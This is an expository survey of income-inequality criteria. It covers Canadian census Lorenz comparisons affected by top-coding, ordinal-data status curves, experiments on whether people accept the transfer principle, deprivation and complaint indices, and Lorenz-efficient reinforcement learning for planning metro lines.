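To protect privacy, public census files replace the highest incomes with a standard figure, a practice called *top-coding*. Statistics Canada raised the replacement figures considerably between the 2001 and 2006 censuses. Top-coding affects only about 1% of people, but men's coefficient of variation rose from 0.81 to 1.40. Beach and Davidson conclude that tests relying on this coefficient are problematic when used with public files.

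The change in top-coding also affects the Lorenz curves, because higher recorded incomes at the top lower everyone else's share. One way to check the size of this effect is to drop the richest tenth and recalculate the shares among the other nine tenths. For men, the cumulative shares still fall between 2000 and 2005, but by at most 0.8 percentage points, compared with up to 7.9 points in the full data. For women, the cumulative shares rise slightly at seven of the eight remaining points and barely change at the eighth.

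So the whole rise in inequality among women in those years comes from the richest tenth, which is where the recording changed. Some of that rise is probably real, since an earlier study by Beach found that the gap between middle and high earnings was widening in this period. Separating the real rise from the effect of the recording change would require the confidential census files. This problem affects the results for 2005–15 and 2015–20 less, although Statistics Canada further refined its top-coding in later censuses.

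#### The crossing between 2000 and 2020

For both women and men, the Lorenz curves for 2000 and 2020 cross. The poorest 80% of women held a slightly larger share of women's income in 2020 than in 2000, while the poorest 90% held a smaller one. The men's curves cross much lower down. The poorest 30% of men held 9.1% of men's income in 2020, up from 9.0% in 2000, while the poorest 90% held 67.2%, down from 71.9%. Lorenz dominance does not rank the men's curves because shares rose at the bottom, although by at most a third of a percentage point, and fell by up to 4.7 points higher up. Men in the fifth tenth gained only 8% in real income over the period, while the average for all men rose by 20%.

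*More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson 2008), written in 1973, compares Lorenz curves that cross by using third-order stochastic dominance, which is closely related to transfer sensitivity. This method can't rank the distributions here, because the 2020 curves start out higher but the coefficient of variation rose for both sexes.

The second-degree criteria that Aaberge and Mogstad applied to Norwegian earnings do produce rankings. For women, accumulating the area under the curves from the poor end ranks 2020 as more equal than 2000. For men, accumulating it from the rich end ranks 2000 as more equal than 2020. Gini coefficients calculated from the ten groups agree, falling from 0.404 to 0.388 for women and rising from 0.392 to 0.420 for men. The top-coding problem affects all these comparisons because incomes were capped at a lower level in 2000. It probably understates the fall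 in inequality among women and overstates the rise among men.

*A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions* (2013) extends this approach from measuring inequality to deciding which of two distributions is better when neither dominates the other. Economists could use the extended approach to compare people's incomes under a policy with an estimate of their incomes without the policy.

### Gaps between women and men

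The same curves can compare two groups in a single year. In all four census years, men's average income was higher than women's in every tenth of the distribution, so men's incomes rank-dominate women's and therefore also generalized Lorenz-dominate them. But measured by income shares, women's incomes were more equal in 2005, 2015 and 2020.

Comparing the groups tenth by tenth shows where the gap narrowed. In 2000, women in the fifth tenth of their distribution had 58% of the income of men in the fifth tenth of theirs, and by 2020 they had 79%. In the poorest tenth, the figure rose from 57% to 73%. In the richest, it rose only from 62% to 64%, but that comparison is uncertain because of the changes in top-coding, which differed by sex.

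Economists who study discrimination have adapted both criteria. Beach and Davidson cite work by Le Breton and others that distinguishes *first-order discrimination*, based on comparing the two groups rank by rank, from *second-order discrimination*, based on Lorenz-type curves. The census gaps alone do not measure discrimination, because total income includes pensions and investment income, and women and men differ in hours worked and jobs held.

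Studies in this tradition, including one by Stephen Jenkins in 1994, therefore estimate what each woman would earn if employers rewarded her qualifications as they reward a man's. Her gap is the difference between this estimate and her actual pay. Suppose two women in one firm have gaps of 0 and 4, and two women in another have gaps of 2 each. The average gap is 2 in both firms. The running totals, starting from the largest gap, are 4 and 4 in the first firm but 2 and 4 in the second, so anyone who thinks one large gap is worse than two small ones would judge discrimination to be at least as bad in the first firm.

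The estimated gaps depend on which characteristics the researcher includes. If employers keep women out of well-paid occupations, a study that treats occupation as a qualification will leave out that part of the discrimination.

### Answers on a scale

Surveys often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The answers have an order but no unit, so a Lorenz comparison can depend on the numbers a researcher assigns to them. Suppose half the people in country P answer "low" and half "middle", while in country Q half answer "middle" and half "high". If the researcher codes the answers as 1, 2 and 3, the less satisfied half holds 33% of the total in P and 40% in Q, so Q looks more equal. If the codes are 1, 2 and 10, which preserve the same order, the shares are 33% and 17%, and P looks more equal.

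Rank dominance does not have this problem, because Q's people give a higher answer than P's at every rank, whatever numbers are used to code the answers. But the transfer principle has no clear meaning here, because there is no way to tell whether one person's step from "low" to "middle" is as large as another's from "high" to "middle".

Frank Cowell and Emmanuel Flachaire solve this by replacing each answer with the person's *status*, which can be defined as the share of people who gave the same answer or a lower one. In both P and Q, the less satisfied half has a status of 1/2 and the other half has 1, so the two countries are equally unequal. If everybody gives the same answer, everybody has a status of 1, and equality is perfect.

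Status is a number between 0 and 1, so one can draw a generalized Lorenz curve of it. Jenkins (2020), in *Inequality comparisons with ordinal data*, proves that two such curves do not cross exactly when all of Cowell and Flachaire's inequality indices agree on the ranking. A new index based on the areas under the curves agrees with them too. Take four people who answer 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a three-point scale, and another four who answer 1, 2, 3 and 3:

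| Answers | Statuses | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.75, 2.75 |

The first group's curve is higher everywhere, so its answers are more equal. Jenkins compared life satisfaction in six countries this way and found that many of the comparisons gave a unanimous ranking.

One can also define status as the share of people who gave the same answer or a *higher* one, and the choice of definition can reverse a ranking. Suppose three people in one group answer "low" and one answers "high", while in a second group one answers "low" and three answer "high". If status is the share who gave the same answer or a lower one, the first group's statuses are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1 and the second's are 0.25, 1, 1 and 1, so the first group is more equal. If it is the share who gave the same answer or a higher one, the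 second group is more equal.

Jenkins also compares these rankings with a criterion by Nicolas Gravel, Brice Magdalou and Patrick Moyes. Their criterion uses changes that bring two people's answers closer together by any number of steps, much as Hammond's equity axiom does for welfare, instead of transfers of a given size.

Despite its name, the generalized Lorenz curve of statuses measures only inequality. A country where everyone is very dissatisfied counts as perfectly equal, so one has to compare levels of satisfaction separately.

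### What two snapshots cannot show

Women's incomes in 2020 rank-dominate those in 2000, but this doesn't mean that every woman, or even most women, had a higher income in 2020. Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 30 in one year and 32, 11 and 21, respectively, in a later year. Sorted, the later incomes are 11, 21 and 32, which is higher at every rank, but the second person has lost 45% of their income and the third has lost 30%.

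The census files are separate samples and do not follow individuals, so they cannot distinguish this case from one in which everyone gained. Establishing Pareto dominance would require a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly.

In a fixed population, snapshots can rule out a Pareto improvement, because a Pareto improvement always produces rank dominance. But real populations change. Between 2015 and 2020, the average income of the richest tenth of men fell by 14%, but some of the richest men of 2015 had died or retired by 2020, and other men had immigrated or left school. In principle, the average could have fallen without any man in both samples losing income. These changes matter more over twenty years, because someone who was 30 in 2000 was 50 in 2020, and people usually earn more at 50.

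The lower limit of $1,000 creates another difficulty. A woman with no income in 2015 and $3,000 in 2020 would join the sample near the bottom and lower the average there, even though she was better off.

Drawing conclusions about welfare from incomes requires further assumptions. Beach and Davidson assume that the same income gives everyone the same welfare, and they use individual incomes because researchers do not agree on how to define a family or adjust for its size. But a woman with an income of $5,000 may be poor, or she may share a household with a partner who earns $150,000.

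They also adjust for inflation with one national price index, although rents and food take up a larger share of a poor household's budget and their prices may rise faster. Income in 2020 included emergency payments but not the isolation, illness or lost work that came with them, so the rise in the women's generalized curve between 2015 and 2020 is good evidence about their incomes but much weaker evidence about how well they were living.

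## Experiments with people: whether they rank distributions as the criterion says

When countries or years are ranked by Lorenz curves, a transfer from a richer to a poorer person counts as a reduction in inequality, wherever in the distribution it happens. Since the 1980s, researchers have been asking people whether they agree. In the best-known questionnaire, most people accepted the principle when they read it in words, but only about a third applied it when comparing lists of incomes.

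### Questionnaires in numbers and in words

Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, questioned 1,108 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Germany. The students had some training in economics but had not studied inequality measurement. One question was which of the lists (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13) was more unequal. The second list results from the first if the person with 7 gives 1 to the person with 4, so by the transfer principle it is more equal. Of the students, 35% agreed, 42% thought the second list was more unequal, and 22% saw no difference.

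A later question described such a transfer in words, and 60% of the students said that inequality had fallen. Another 24% chose the answer that nobody can say in advance what happens to inequality, because a transfer also changes other people's relative positions. The students could then revise their earlier answers, but most of those whose two answers conflicted did not want to.

In 2016 Jancewicz repeated the questionnaire with 132 economics and sociology students in Warsaw (*Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*). The table shows support for the transfer principle and two other axioms behind Lorenz dominance.

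| Students who agree that | 1992, numbers | 1992, words | Poland, numbers | Poland, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a progressive transfer reduces inequality | 35% | 60% | 38% | 55% |
| copying the whole population changes nothing | 58% | 66% | 51% | 60% |
| doubling every income changes nothing | 51% | 47% | 42% | 45% |

The figures for doubling probably overstate support for scale invariance. Someone who accepts it should also say that adding 5 to every income reduces inequality, but only 37% of the 1992 students and 16% of the Polish students gave both answers. In Poland, 24% said that neither change affected inequality, which implies that (1000, 1001, 1002) is as unequal as (1000, 2000, 3000). When Jancewicz interviewed some of these students, they said that "the same" had sometimes meant "I don't know".

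According to Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, 76% of the subjects in Amiel and Cowell's *Thinking About Inequality* (1999) rejected the full set of Lorenz axioms. Anyone who rejected a single axiom counted as rejecting the set, so this figure had to be at least as high as the rejection rate for any one axiom. If the students in the 1992 questionnaire had answered the three verbal questions independently of one another, about 19% would have accepted all three axioms, close to the remaining 24%.

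#### What the students said when asked

Jancewicz interviewed ten of the Polish students, nine of whom had given inconsistent answers. Most had not noticed that the numerical question involved a transfer. Several had noticed that the incomes in (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) are evenly spaced, while the other list breaks the pattern and leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest.

The verbal question made the students think of obvious cases, such as a rich person giving to a poor one, rather than a poor person giving to someone even poorer. When they saw that their numerical answer conflicted with the transfer principle, they reluctantly gave up the principle or changed the answer. One student said that the principle "seems fair, except in the case here".

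In the Polish sample, the answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. 23% of the students accepted the principle both times, compared with about 21% expected by chance. The questionnaire therefore doesn't show that 55% of these students hold the principle and sometimes misapply it, or that 62% oppose it.

### A paid experiment with twelve distributions

Traub and colleagues tested the criteria with real money. Their subjects were 252 students at the University of Hannover, mostly of economics, business and industrial engineering. Each student ranked twelve distributions from best to worst, without ties. Each distribution consisted of five annual incomes, one for each fifth of an imaginary country's population. There were four groups:

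- **Lottery (65 students).** The instructions described the five amounts as equally likely prizes and did not mention incomes. The experimenters later drew two of the twelve lotteries and paid each of five randomly chosen students a prize from the one that student had ranked higher.
- **Individual choice (60 students).** The payments worked in the same way, but the instructions described the lists as income distributions.
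- **Social preferences (61 students).** One randomly chosen student came to the front, and that student's ranking decided the payments for a group of five that included the student.
- **Social planner (66 students).** One student decided for five others and received nothing.

In every group, the students ranked the distributions before anyone knew who would hold which position. The experimenters paid one thousandth of the listed income, so a student could win up to €125, and the average payment was about €37.

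Since positions were unknown, nobody could compare the same person's income in two lists. Traub and colleagues therefore used *absolute Pareto dominance*, in which the lowest income in one list is at least as high as the highest income in the other. For example, a list that pays everyone at least €35,000 dominates one that pays everyone €30,000. The table shows how often the students ranked the dominating list lower. The last row uses the published averages to isolate the pairs that generalized Lorenz dominance ranks but rank dominance does not.

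| Criterion | Pairs | Lottery | Individual choice | Social preferences | Social planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Pareto dominance | 4 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 19.7% | 15.5% |
| Rank dominance | 15 | 7.4% | 8.2% | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| Transfer principle | 17 | 34.8% | 42.2% | 54.4% | 38.4% |
| Lorenz dominance | 53 | 40.3% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Generalized Lorenz dominance | 41 | 22.6% | 24.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% |
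| Generalized Lorenz without rank dominance | 26 | 31.3% | 34.5% | 45.0% | 34.5% |

The students followed rank dominance well compared with someone ranking the lists at random, who would break each criterion half the time. They broke it about equally often whether or not the richer list was also more unequal, so Traub and colleagues attribute most of these violations to error.

Generalized Lorenz dominance also seems to do fairly well, but 15 of its 41 pairs are cases of rank dominance. In the other 26, where the criterion needs the transfer principle, the violation rate was between 31% and 45%. The students' behaviour therefore supports counting gains as improvements much more than it supports favouring equality.

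In the four pairs with absolute Pareto dominance, Lorenz dominance gives the opposite ranking, so students had to violate one criterion or the other. More generally, in 25 of the 53 pairs the more equal list did not also have generalized Lorenz dominance. Students in the lottery group ranked the more equal list lower 54% of the time in these 25 pairs and 28% of the time in the others. The rate was also higher in these pairs for the individual-choice group (41% versus 31%) and the social planners (45% versus 32%), but it was lower for the social-preferences group (36% versus 41%).

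(Two published details are wrong. The list with incomes of 35, 35, 50, 55 and 60 thousand does not Lorenz-dominate the one with 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 thousand, because the poorest two fifths hold 29.8% of the total in the former and 30% in the latter. The acceptance rate of 75% for the individual-choice group in the second kind of pair should be 69%, judging by the average number of violations. Neither changes the conclusions.)

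#### Why the groups differed

The average scores of particular lists are more informative than the violation rates. A list scored 11 points if a student put it first and 0 if they put it last.

| Incomes in thousands of euros | Lottery | Individual choice | Social preferences | Social planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 6.22 | 5.55 | 3.16 | 5.30 |
| 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 4.78 | 6.45 | 8.07 | 6.03 |
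| 20, 30, 30, 30, 40 | 4.89 | 5.02 | 5.64 | 5.89 |
| 35, 35, 50, 55, 60 | 9.25 | 9.40 | 8.92 | 8.65 |
| 0, 30, 40, 125, 125 | 6.43 | 3.37 | 1.20 | 4.02 |

The social-preferences group disliked both extremes. They ranked the perfectly equal list near the bottom, which helps explain why they did worse than chance on the transfer principle, since six of its 17 tests involve that list. Traub and colleagues suggest that students who would share in the outcome wanted a distribution that was acceptably equal but still gave them a chance of doing better than the others.

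Wording also mattered. The lottery and individual-choice groups had identical payment rules, yet the median score of the list with a zero income was 9 in the former and 1 in the latter. Students were happy to gamble on this list but not to recommend it as an income distribution. The comparison is imperfect because the lottery group took part a year later. In *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, Amiel and Cowell (2001) asked 346 students about the income risk facing a migrant to one of two regions, and asked 236 others similar questions about inequality. The answers depended on both the context and the level of incomes.

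These results weaken the argument that inequality aversion is simply risk aversion behind a veil of ignorance, although they don't affect the mathematical equivalence between the two. Among the seven lists with the same average income, the lottery group's ranking was almost identical to a risk-averse person's, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.79 for individual choice, 0.59 for the social planners and −0.02 for the social-preferences group.

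Traub and colleagues attribute many violations of the transfer principle to a taste for random procedures. If two people want one indivisible good, a planner may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to one of them. But none of the students could choose such a coin toss, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Traub and colleagues acknowledge that a mild liking for inequality, or a concern for the overall shape of a distribution, would also fit the results.

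One comparison in the table supports the idea that people care about a distribution's shape. A transfer of 5,000 from the fourth person to the second turns (20, 25, 30, 35, 40) into (20, 30, 30, 30, 40). Every group except the lottery group scored the original, evenly spaced list higher, as the Polish interviews suggested they would.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Lorenz, Pareto, Pigou* (2003), compared students who ranked lists for their own payoff with people who ranked them as social planners. Those with their own money at stake violated the Pareto criteria and generalized Lorenz dominance less often than the planners, but violated Lorenz dominance and the transfer principle more often. Both groups widely rejected *tail independence*, which requires that the choice between two lists not depend on incomes at one end that both lists share. Any welfare function that adds up a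 function of each income satisfies tail independence.

### Choosing between two distributions

Support for the Pareto criterion was higher in a task simpler than ranking twelve lists at once. In *Preferences over income distribution* (2019), Cetre, Lobeck and colleagues let people in small groups, set up to resemble firms, choose between two payoff distributions. When one distribution was more unequal but left everyone at least as well off, every participant preferred it, whether payoffs depended on merit or luck.

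People were no longer unanimous when they knew their positions in advance. While 75% still preferred the Pareto-dominant distribution, 25% chose to destroy money at the top even though nobody gained. This is levelling down, but these participants knew who would be ahead of them, so their choices may reflect envy or rivalry rather than a belief that equality has value in itself.

Most participants chose the more equal distribution when the choice affected neither their own income nor the total. When it affected their own income but not the total, 20% were willing to give up some of that income to reduce inequality. Before people know their own positions in the distribution, they therefore seem to agree on gains for everyone but disagree about how much equality is worth.

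### A representative sample and transfers with solidarity

Most of these experiments used students, but Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, questioned 1,028 people representative of the French population. They also tested whether people reject the transfer principle because a transfer like the one in the 1992 question gives nothing to the poorest person and takes nothing from the richest.

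Chateauneuf and Moyes had proposed three kinds of transfer that avoid one or both of these features. Under *solidarity among the poor*, anyone poorer than a recipient must receive at least as much. Under *solidarity among the rich*, anyone richer than a giver must give at least as much. The last kind requires both. Applied to the 1992 questionnaire's first list, (1, 4, 7, 10, 13), they could work as follows:

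| Kind of transfer | Who gives and receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | third person gives 1 to the second | 1, 5, 6, 10, 13 |
| Solidarity among the poor | third gives 1, poorest two get 0.5 each | 1.5, 4.5, 6, 10, 13 |
| Solidarity among the rich | richest three give 0.33 each, second gets 1 | 1, 5, 6.67, 9.67, 12.67 |
| Both | richest three give 0.33 each, poorest two get 0.5 each | 1.5, 4.5, 6.67, 9.67, 12.67 |

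In the numerical questions, respondents judged ordinary transfers to reduce inequality 38% of the time, and transfers with both kinds of solidarity 62% of the time. Solidarity among the poor seemed to matter more than solidarity among the rich. The differences were smaller when the questions described the transfers in words.

Confusion partly explains the French results, because acceptance of ordinary transfers rose to 52% among people who answered all four test questions correctly. But 67% of these people accepted transfers with both kinds of solidarity, so concern for those left behind seems to matter too. Self-interest cannot explain the gap, since the respondents were judging an imaginary society.

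It is harder to tell whether people also care about the middle for its own sake. In the 1992 example the giver is the middle person, and the critics may have thought that someone richer should pay. In a questionnaire by Michele Bernasconi, which Traub and colleagues describe, respondents gave more support to transfers that involved the bottom of the distribution, except when the options were lotteries. This also suggests that people care most about the poorest.

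The pattern varied little with respondents' gender, education, political views or employment. In an earlier study, *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?*, Amiel, Cowell and Slottje (2004) compared economics students at 17 US universities by characteristics such as family income, ethnicity, sex, age and university ranking.

#### The median person and the Gini coefficient

Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated a welfare function for each respondent. For 70% of the respondents, an *extended Gini* function, which weights incomes by rank, fitted better than a sum of a function of each income, as in Atkinson's index.

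Under a model with only one parameter per person, over 80% of those who passed the test questions appeared to accept the transfer principle. Under point-by-point estimates of the weights, only 10% to 36% did, depending on the method. The one-parameter model can only represent people as accepting the principle at every rank or rejecting it at every rank, so it classifies people who generally favour the poor as accepting every transfer, including the ones they reject.

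The median respondent's weights were nevertheless almost exactly those of the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient may therefore be a good compromise between different views, but the median could also be close to it because individual errors cancel out. Most individual respondents did not agree with it.

### Criteria based on deprivation and complaints

If people judge incomes by comparison with those above them, a criterion can start from these comparisons. Economists define a person's *deprivation* as the sum of the gaps between their income and each higher income, divided by the size of the population. The philosopher Larry Temkin has a similar idea, that worse-off people have a *complaint* about inequality whether or not they voice it. *Gini, Deprivation and Complaints* (Cowell 2006) describes three possible reference points for a complaint: the best-off person, everyone better off,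 and the average. The average is awkward because it is unclear what complaint someone above it could have.

For the two lists in the 1992 questionnaire, the figures are as follows:

| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation in (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deprivation in (1, 5, 6, 10, 13) | 6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Complaint against the richest, first list | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
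| Complaint against the richest, second list | 12 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The transfer makes the second person less deprived and the third more deprived. Average deprivation falls from 2.4 to 2.32, so adding up deprivation doesn't support the critics of the transfer principle. Shlomo Yitzhaki showed in 1979 that average deprivation equals the Gini coefficient multiplied by the mean, so the transfer also lowers the Gini coefficient.

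Magdalou and Moyes (2008), in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, compare people rank by rank instead. A person's *non-deprivation* is the mean income minus their deprivation, which equals

$$ND_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min\big(x_i, x_{(k)}\big).$$

Person $k$'s non-deprivation is what the average income would be if nobody had more than person $k$. One list dominates another if its non-deprivation is at least as high at every rank. Neither of the questionnaire's two lists dominates the other, because the transfer raises the second person's figure from 3.4 to 4.2 and lowers the third person's from 5.2 to 4.8. The criterion therefore does not rank the two lists, so no respondent's answer contradicts it, but it also gives respondents no guidance.

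For two people, non-deprivation dominance is the same as generalized Lorenz dominance. For more people, it ranks every pair that rank dominance ranks and some others, but not every pair that generalized Lorenz dominance ranks. For example, (1, 4, 8, 9) dominates (1, 4, 7, 10) in this sense because the transfer comes from the richest person. Magdalou and Moyes prove that one list dominates another exactly when gains and transfers with solidarity among the rich can turn the second list into the first.

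The same ranking results if all extended Gini functions agree in which each person's weight is at least the average weight of everyone richer. This condition is weaker than the one for the generalized Ginis, whose weights must fall at every rank.

A sum of a function of each person's income cannot express this weaker view. A transfer from the richest person to the poorest meets every solidarity requirement, and its effect on the sum depends only on those two people's incomes. If the sum rises after every such transfer, it must also rise after the same transfer when some people are richer than the giver and others are poorer than the receiver. Anyone who wants solidarity must therefore let the value of a transfer depend on the incomes of people it doesn't affect.

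Indices based on complaints allow more disagreement. Cowell describes a family of them, developed with Udo Ebert, that raise each person's complaint against the richest person to a power and combine the results with weights. With equal weights on the four people who have complaints, the sum of the complaints is 30 for both lists, so inequality stays the same. The sum of their squares falls from 270 to 266, so an index that squares complaints shows inequality falling. The sum of their square roots rises from 10.65 to 10.67, so an index that uses square roots shows it rising. Each of the three answers in the questionnaire therefore fits some complaint index.

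A transfer from the richest person is an improvement by every index in the family. Every other transfer is an improvement by an index only if its power is greater than 1 and its weights never rise from poorer to richer people, or its power is exactly 1 and its weights fall at every step. The indices that meet one of these conditions all rank two lists the same way exactly when one list's running totals of complaints, starting with the poorest person, are nowhere higher than the other's. This is a generalized Lorenz comparison of how far each income lies below the highest.

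*Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature* (2026) uses indices that depend on how sharply the Lorenz curve bends, and a transfer within the middle class may leave them unchanged.

People's priorities also differ from the standard theory when there are several goods. In a questionnaire by Tarroux, most respondents minded the same people being short of every good more than they minded each good being unequally distributed.

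### Whether public opinion counts against an axiom

Traub and colleagues argue that high rejection rates "certainly do not call into question the basic normative content" of an axiom like the transfer principle. An axiom about what is fair does not predict what people will say, so their disagreement cannot refute it, just as common mistakes about probability do not refute probability theory.

The early work of Pigou and Dalton left room for several versions of the transfer principle. In *Distributional orderings and the transfer principle*, Amiel and Cowell (1996) argue that the version economists adopted after 1970 may be inappropriate, given how people seem to perceive inequality. Jancewicz adds that governments measure inequality largely because citizens care about it, so citizens' views about what it means should count alongside those of economists and policymakers.

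The comparison with probability is weaker than it looks. Someone who bets against the laws of probability can lose money by their own standards, which often changes their mind. Objecting to a transfer from a person with 7 to a person with 4 brings no such loss, and the Polish students who saw the conflict in their answers were not eager to side with the principle. Their objection may also be reasonable, since the criteria based on deprivation can respect it and still rank distributions consistently.

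However, the questionnaires mostly ask whether *inequality* has fallen. The answers can show that economists use the word differently from other people, but not that the transfer makes society worse, because someone can think inequality has risen and still welcome the help to the person with 4. The Hannover experiment avoids this problem by asking for preferences among distributions, but its students often had their own money at stake.

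Students are an unusual group and most of these samples were not random, so Jancewicz does not test differences between countries for significance or treat the percentages as estimates for any wider population. Amiel and Cowell chose students in 1992 partly because they seemed unlikely to make arithmetical mistakes, which suits a study of whether people who understand a principle find it obvious. Rejection by one group of thoughtful people shows that a principle is not self-evident, but it does not show how common rejection is. Ueda and Hasegawa (2002), in *Perception of Income Distribution*, found that Japanese students differed from Amiel and Cowell's on some questions, so the results may not generalize everywhere. On the transfer principle, however, the students were a fair guide, since the acceptance rate in the numerical questions was 35% in the 1992 samples, 38% in Warsaw and 38% in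 the representative French sample.

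## Computer experiments: Lorenz dominance as a goal for planning and recommendation systems

Programs that plan metro lines or rank profiles on a dating site also choose among distributions, because each option serves some groups better than others. Their designers usually don't know how much weight each group should get, so a common solution is to have the program find all the Pareto-efficient options and let a person pick one.

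Comparing options by Pareto dominance works with two or three groups but badly with ten. One option Pareto-dominates another only if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one, and this becomes less likely as the number of groups grows. If the benefits to each group were independent random numbers, Pareto dominance would rank half of all pairs of options with two groups, but only one pair in 512 with ten. Unless there were very many options, almost all of them would then be efficient. Some efficient options are also very unequal. For example, if a metro line serves one district better than any other proposed line would, it is Pareto-efficient even if it bypasses every other district.

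Lorenz-efficient options are a subset of the Pareto-efficient ones, so designers who use generalized Lorenz dominance get a shorter list with fewer lopsided options. They don't have to choose weights, but they must treat benefits to different groups as comparable and accept the transfer principle.

### An early method: covering the list with a few policies

*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* introduced the criterion to planning under uncertainty in 2013. There, a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation, and each action brings a reward for each objective. Even the list of Lorenz-efficient policies can be very long, so the article approximates it with a short list. With a tolerance of 5%, every Lorenz-efficient policy must have a counterpart on the short list whose running totals, increased by 5%, are at least as high as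 that policy's.

The search uses linear programming, a standard method for problems in which all the conditions are weighted sums. Computing running totals normally requires sorting the rewards, which a linear program can't do directly, so the search uses an equivalent formula that needs no sorting. The sum of the $k$ smallest rewards equals the largest value, over all possible poverty lines $t$, of $kt$ minus the combined shortfall below $t$. For A = (2, 4, 6) and $k = 2$, a line at 4 gives 8 − 2 = 6, which matches 2 + 4.

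In tests on random problems with 50 situations, five actions and three objectives, this method took 5.4 seconds at a tolerance of 5%, while approximating the Pareto-efficient list first and then removing the dominated policies took 265.7 seconds. In one deliberately difficult example, more than 500 million results are Lorenz-efficient, but four of them cover the whole list within 5% and one covers it within 20%. The largest total on that list is only a fifth larger than the smallest, so choosing the most equal result never reduces the total by much.

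The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and the tests used small, artificial problems. Later researchers turned to neural networks, which can handle larger problems but do not guarantee the tolerance.

### Teaching a network to draw metro lines

Michailidis and colleagues ran the largest test so far, and the journal version of their paper appeared in March 2026. Their program plans one transport line at a time in either Xi'an, China, divided into 841 square cells, or Amsterdam, divided into 1,645. It starts from a fixed cell and moves to one of the eight neighboring cells at each step, for up to 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam.

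Michailidis and colleagues group the cells by average house price into two to ten groups of equal size. A group's benefit is the percentage of its travel demand that the line serves. For Xi'an, the demand figures come from the movements of 25 million mobile phones over a month. No such data were available for Amsterdam, so they estimate demand there with a formula based on population and distance.

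The program uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and recording the results. Its neural network takes three inputs: the current cell, the number of steps left and a target list of benefits, such as 4% for the first group and 3% for the second. It returns a probability for each possible next move. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Pick one of the Lorenz-efficient results among the lines in memory and raise its benefits by a small random amount.
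2. Give the network this slightly better list as its target, let it draw a line, and record the benefits that the line really delivers.
3. Add the line to the memory. If the memory is full, drop the lines whose benefits are furthest from any Lorenz-efficient result, with a penalty for lines that are nearly the same as others.
4. Train the network to reproduce the moves in the remembered lines when its target is the list that each line delivered.

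After training, a planner can request any of the efficient lists, and the network draws the corresponding line. The method adapts Pareto Conditioned Networks, which work in the same way but keep the lines closest to the Pareto-efficient results. Comparing the two therefore mainly shows the effect of changing the criterion.

#### Results

In Xi'an, the Pareto method kept fewer than ten policies when there were two or three groups, but more than sixty with ten groups. The Lorenz method kept fewer than ten throughout.

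Michailidis and colleagues scored the methods on three measures. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region of outcomes that the policies on a list match or exceed, so lists that cover many different trade-offs score higher. *Expected utility* is the average score that many hypothetical planners, each with different weights for the groups, get from their best policy on the list. *Sen welfare* is the total benefit multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The table shows results for Xi'an, averaged over five runs. Higher is better for the first two measures, and a lower Gini coefficient means more equal benefits.

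| Xi'an | 2 groups | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, Pareto method | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Hypervolume, Lorenz method | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Sen welfare, Pareto method | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Sen welfare, Lorenz method | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Gini coefficient, Pareto method | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gini coefficient, Lorenz method | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

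The Lorenz method scored highest on hypervolume with more than four groups, on expected utility with more than six, and on Sen welfare with any number of groups.

The lead on Sen welfare is the least surprising, because Sen welfare is a generalized Gini function, and a line that generalized Lorenz-dominates another always scores higher on it. Michailidis and colleagues write that their method "is designed to maximize Sen Welfare".

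The other two measures don't reward equality for its own sake, so they are a fairer test. As expected, the Pareto method did better on both with few groups, but it fell behind with more. Michailidis and colleagues explain that there are then too many Pareto-efficient results for the network to learn to reproduce them all. The limits on training and memory probably matter too. Every method had 30,000 steps, and the memory held at most 100 lines, which sixty or more different policies would mostly fill. The study doesn't show whether the Pareto method would catch up with more training and a larger memory.

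In Amsterdam, the Lorenz method again had higher Sen welfare than the Pareto method with every number of groups, although with four groups the difference (0.45 against 0.42) was within the margin of error. The benefits were still far from equal. With ten groups, the Gini coefficient was 0.57 for the Lorenz method and 0.74 for the Pareto method. A line of ten steps can't serve ten scattered groups equally well, and Lorenz efficiency doesn't require equal benefits.

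### What the parameter λ does

Some planners may want to see less equal options too. Michailidis and colleagues therefore add a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and compare two lists by a mixture of the sorted amounts and the running totals. In the notation used here, the entry for rank $k$ is

$$\lambda x_{(k)} + (1-\lambda) S_k \;=\; x_{(k)} + (1-\lambda) S_{k-1}.$$

One list dominates another if none of its entries is lower and at least one is higher. At $\lambda = 0$ the entries are the running totals, so the test is generalized Lorenz dominance. The set of efficient options provably never shrinks as $\lambda$ rises, and it always stays within the Pareto-efficient set.

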